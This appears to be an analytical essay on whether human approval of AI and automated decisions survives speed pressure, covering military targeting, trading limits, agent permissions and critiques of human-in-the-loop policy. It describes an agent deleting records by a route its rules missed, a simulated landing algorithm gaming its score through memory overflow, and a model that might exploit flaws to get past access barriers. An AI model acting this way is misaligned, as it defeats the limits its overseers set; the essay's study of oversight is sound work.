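Hill and Gerras assume that officers in a future war will be unable to slow the "decision clock". That is right when a missile is approaching, but in other cases the reviewer's own side decides how much time there is. Their example is Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer said another 36,000 targets were always waiting, and another user said he spent 20 seconds on each. Reviewing 36,000 targets takes 200 hours at that rate and would take 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The military itself chose to generate those targets, and commanders could have asked for a shorter list.

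The designers of an AI planner can similarly make it finish one stage of work before it proposes a change, or let it adjust small steps freely and stop for approval only before it takes a new kind of action. If it revises its plan 200 times a day but only four revisions involve a new kind of action, a person has to review only those four, provided that the system can identify them.

Legislators could also require a minimum delay before an attack. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She relies partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving with more time, up to about seven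 seconds. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences against projectiles already in flight.

Prengaman and colleagues allow 15 seconds for a manual decision about a radar contact, three times as long. The drivers also faced an easier question than whether a target is hostile and lawful to attack. Approval could therefore still be a formality with a button that unlocks after five seconds. Still, Viteznik is right that when a target poses no immediate threat, how fast to attack is a policy choice.

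Designers and legislators do not choose freely, though, because the reward for dropping approval grows as machines improve. If a machine needs time m for its part of each planning cycle and a person needs time h to review the plan, then

speed-up from dropping approval = (m + h) / m

If the review takes 15 minutes and the rest of the cycle takes ten hours, dropping the review makes the cycle only 2.5% faster. If AI cuts the rest to six minutes, dropping the same 15-minute review makes the cycle 3.5 times as fast, because the review now accounts for 71% of the total time.

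In cyber defence, attackers set much of the pace. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028. That projection extends a short trend a long way, but even an average of less than a day leaves little time to review a patch carefully.

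### Whether the side that waits loses

A faster planning cycle helps only if something important changes in the time it saves, such as the position of a mobile launcher. The faster side also makes mistakes faster. Suppose one plan in a hundred contains a serious error and a 15-minute review catches half of these errors. A force that acts on a new plan every six minutes without review carries out 240 plans a day, with a 91% chance that at least one contains a serious error. A force that reviews each plan first carries out about 69, and the chance falls to 29%. If such errors destroy its own aircraft or expose its own troops, the faster force may well lose.

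That consideration may not restrain a force that expects defeat within hours, since such a force has little to gain from avoiding later mistakes. The consideration also carries less weight when civilians or neutral countries suffer the harm.

A rule that binds every competitor would remove the advantage of dropping approval. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), three American law professors, argue in *Humans in the Loop* that when no law governs human involvement, the search for efficiency tends to push people out of decisions. They call leaving this unregulated a policy choice, and suggest that the SEC could in principle have required a person to approve every trade. Trading would have been slower and more expensive for investors, but no firm could have gained on another by skipping the step. An exchange that delays incoming orders for everyone relies on the same principle.

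Such a rule is much harder to enforce between hostile states. The SEC can demand a firm's records and fine it. An arms inspector can count missile launchers, but a launcher that waits for approval looks the same as one that fires automatically, and its crew may be able to change the setting in moments. A ban on a whole type of weapon would be easier to check than a promise to require human approval. The claim that those who wait for approval will lose is therefore more convincing for armies at war than for companies under a common regulator.

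### How often approval gives way

Hill and Gerras predict that overloaded officers will cope by bundling many recommendations into one approval, accepting whatever the machine recommends, or changing its settings without permission so that fewer recommendations need their approval. In each case an official could still say that a human was in the loop.

Liability law can encourage this pretence. Crootof and colleagues note that American judges often blame robot accidents on the operator. A company may therefore want someone to approve a machine's decisions even if she cannot influence them, because she will take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If this incentive is strong, nominal approval could last longer than real approval or openly automatic decisions.

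These accounts of how approval can fail are plausible, but they do not show how often it does. Hill and Gerras and The Cipher Brief both use Lavender as their main example, so it counts as only one case. The Cipher Brief adds Microsoft's "Digital Escort" programme, in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems while less skilled staff in the United States entered the changes for them. These escorts were a nominal check because they often lacked the skill to understand what they were approving, a problem that neither AI nor speed caused.

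Choosing cases because of how they turned out is called selection on the outcome. Suppose 100 fields come under pressure for speed, and people stop approving decisions in 20 of them. Accidents and inquiries draw attention to 18 of those 20. Of the 80 fields where people go on approving decisions without incident, writers notice only four. That gives them 22 cases, 18 of which ended in the loss of approval, so they might conclude that this happens 82% of the time when the true figure is 20%. Studying the 18 failures would still help explain why people stop approving decisions, but it could not show how likely that is in the next field.

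The same objection applies to air defence, high-frequency trading and cyber response, which people usually cite because machines act so fast there. A fair count must also include decisions that people kept for themselves, such as nuclear launch, and decisions that they took back from machines, as commanders did with Patriot in 2003.

Michigan's unemployment agency gave up human approval even though no rival or deadline forced it to act quickly. Its software, MIDAS, accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. The errors became so expensive that, after a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

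Crootof and colleagues give reasons for removing people that are unrelated to speed, so not every removal is evidence of speed pressure. The National Security Agency reportedly limited human review of the data it collected because it reasoned that processing by machine alone would not legally count as a search.

Defenders of the inevitability argument can fairly answer that a benefits office is poor evidence about missile defence. The most informative comparisons are between fields with similar deadlines and rivals, and there are far fewer of those. A count based on official rules would also overstate how often approval survives. If 80 fields still require approval but reviewers in 50 of them check nothing, real approval has survived in only 30. Finding those 50 would require testing reviewers with planted errors, as companies have begun to do with people who supervise AI agents.

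### Limits on a machine that can choose new means

How well authorisation in advance works depends on what the machine can do.

| | Missile-defence gun | Trading program | General AI planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Aim, fire or stop | Buy, sell or cancel, at a chosen price and quantity | Run commands, write programs, send messages and combine these in new ways |
| A useful limit | Directions in which it may not fire | The largest number of shares it may hold | The tools, accounts and files it may use |
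| What the limit can miss | A friendly ship in a permitted direction | Orders from many firms that are harmful only in combination | A harmful result reached entirely by permitted steps |

A cap on a trading program's holdings applies whatever bug the program has, even one nobody imagined. A general planner's actions have no common measure, like holdings, that could be capped. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but an agent that does one and then the other may have leaked the file.

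The number of possible plans also grows quickly with the number of possible actions. Five actions allow 625 different four-step plans, and 200 allow 1.6 billion. Nobody can set one numerical limit that covers everything four commands might do together. A trading program can also send its orders in billions of different sequences, but a limit on its holdings covers them all, so size alone is not the problem.

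Suppose the engineer with the memory leak forbids her agent to delete customer records. The agent needs to free space, so it shortens how long the database keeps old records, and the routine clean-up that night deletes them. The agent has obeyed the rule as she wrote it. She could have banned that change too, but only if she had thought of it. If she had reviewed the plan, she might have recognised the danger immediately.

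An attentive reviewer can catch harms that nobody described beforehand, which a list of banned actions cannot do. Similarly, Crootof and colleagues point out that human experts know a good deal that they cannot put into rules. They note that programmers must make many choices to turn even a speed limit into code.

A small set of actions does not guarantee safety either. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that had to land a simulated plane on an aircraft carrier with as little force as possible. It found that an enormous force would overflow the program's memory and register as a tiny one, so it received a perfect score for a landing that would have killed the pilot. The algorithm controlled little besides the force, but it searched for whatever produced the best score. A missile-defence gun may misapply its rules, but it does not search for ways around them. A general AI planner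 has a wide choice of actions and also searches for new ways to reach its goal, so advance authorisation is a weaker safeguard for it than for the gun, at least if the limits are bans.

A list of permitted actions works better. The engineer could let the agent read logs, restart the service at most twice and add at most two machines. She can estimate the worst these actions could do, even in combination. Changing how long the database keeps records is not on the list, so the agent would have to stop and ask. But each entry must be narrow, unlike the standing rules that let some coding agents run almost any program.

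Narrowing the permitted actions also gives people time to review the plans that still need approval. The supervisor in the earlier example receives 40 revised plans an hour and needs three minutes to review each. If 70% of those plans use only listed actions and need no approval, the other 12 take 36 minutes to review. By the earlier queue formula, each would then take seven and a half minutes on average, including the wait. The agent becomes less flexible, however, because it must wait for permission to use an unexpected repair, and such repairs are a large part of the reason to use a planner instead of a fixed script.

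The company could instead limit what the agent can reach. If the agent has no password for the live database, it cannot carry out any plan to change the records that requires one, even a plan nobody foresaw. This works only if the agent cannot get around the barrier. According to Anthropic's description, cited in The Cipher Brief, its Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws with little or no human input. A planner with that ability might get past a software barrier that would stop an ordinary program. The agent might also need the password to do its job.

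A second AI model could review each plan at machine speed, as automatic reviewers for coding agents do with single actions. Such a reviewer can recognise some dangers that nobody listed in advance, and Anthropic's reviewer caught far more planted commands than its human testers did. People would then control the planner only indirectly, by training and testing the reviewer. That could well be safer than approval by a tired person, but it is weaker than approval by an attentive person who understands the plan, particularly if the two models share blind spots.

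### Whether approval was ever a reliable safeguard

Some scholars doubt that requiring human approval ever provided much control. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies. He found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Requiring oversight may even do harm by creating a false sense of security and making a faulty algorithm look acceptable. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on one reason people struggle with oversight, which is that they have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

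If Green is right, less is lost when human approval disappears, and preset limits have a lower standard to meet. But he does not propose simply removing people. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, he wants institutions to examine whether the decision is suitable for an algorithm at all, and whether there is evidence that the planned human oversight works.

Green's proposal is also a form of advance authorisation, so it has the same difficulty with general planners. An agency can use thousands of old claims to test software that assesses benefit claims. But it can test a planner that may choose new methods only in the situations that somebody thought to include. Green would have agencies consider how much discretion a decision requires and how far they can trust the algorithm. Open-ended work tends to do badly on both counts because it produces unusual cases, which require discretion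 and for which there is little past evidence.

Lawmakers fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap ("men are better at", "machines are better at") when they expect that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. It may instead combine their weaknesses. In 2017, taking control from a machine made the destroyer USS John McCain less safe. The captain had found the ship's new navigation system unreliable and put it into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer control of the steering without realising it. The ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died.

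In Michigan, 44% of fraud accusations were wrong when a person reviewed them, compared with 93% when the software acted alone. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the large gap suggests that human review helped. An error rate of 44% is still high, so the agency needed better software at least as much as it needed reviewers.

A person may also be asked to approve decisions for reasons other than catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, which include explaining a decision to the person it affects, taking responsibility for it and slowing the process down. Preset limits can stop some errors, but they don't give someone who lost her benefits an explanation. Whether another safeguard can replace approval depends on which of these roles the approver was meant to fill.

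Critics of mandatory approval disagree about what should be done. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail. It finds that the causes are often outside the reviewer's control and urges lawmakers not to scapegoat reviewers. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, contrasts the demand for a human in the loop with evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Crootof and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which Lobel argued for sometimes forbidding human intervention where it would add error or bias.

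Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that American policymakers, by contrast, are quickly making human review their default safeguard for AI in government. This counts against the prediction that institutions will abolish approval, but not against the prediction that they will keep it in name only. If lawmakers require more reviews without giving reviewers more time, the number of approval steps could rise while reviewers do any real checking at fewer of them.
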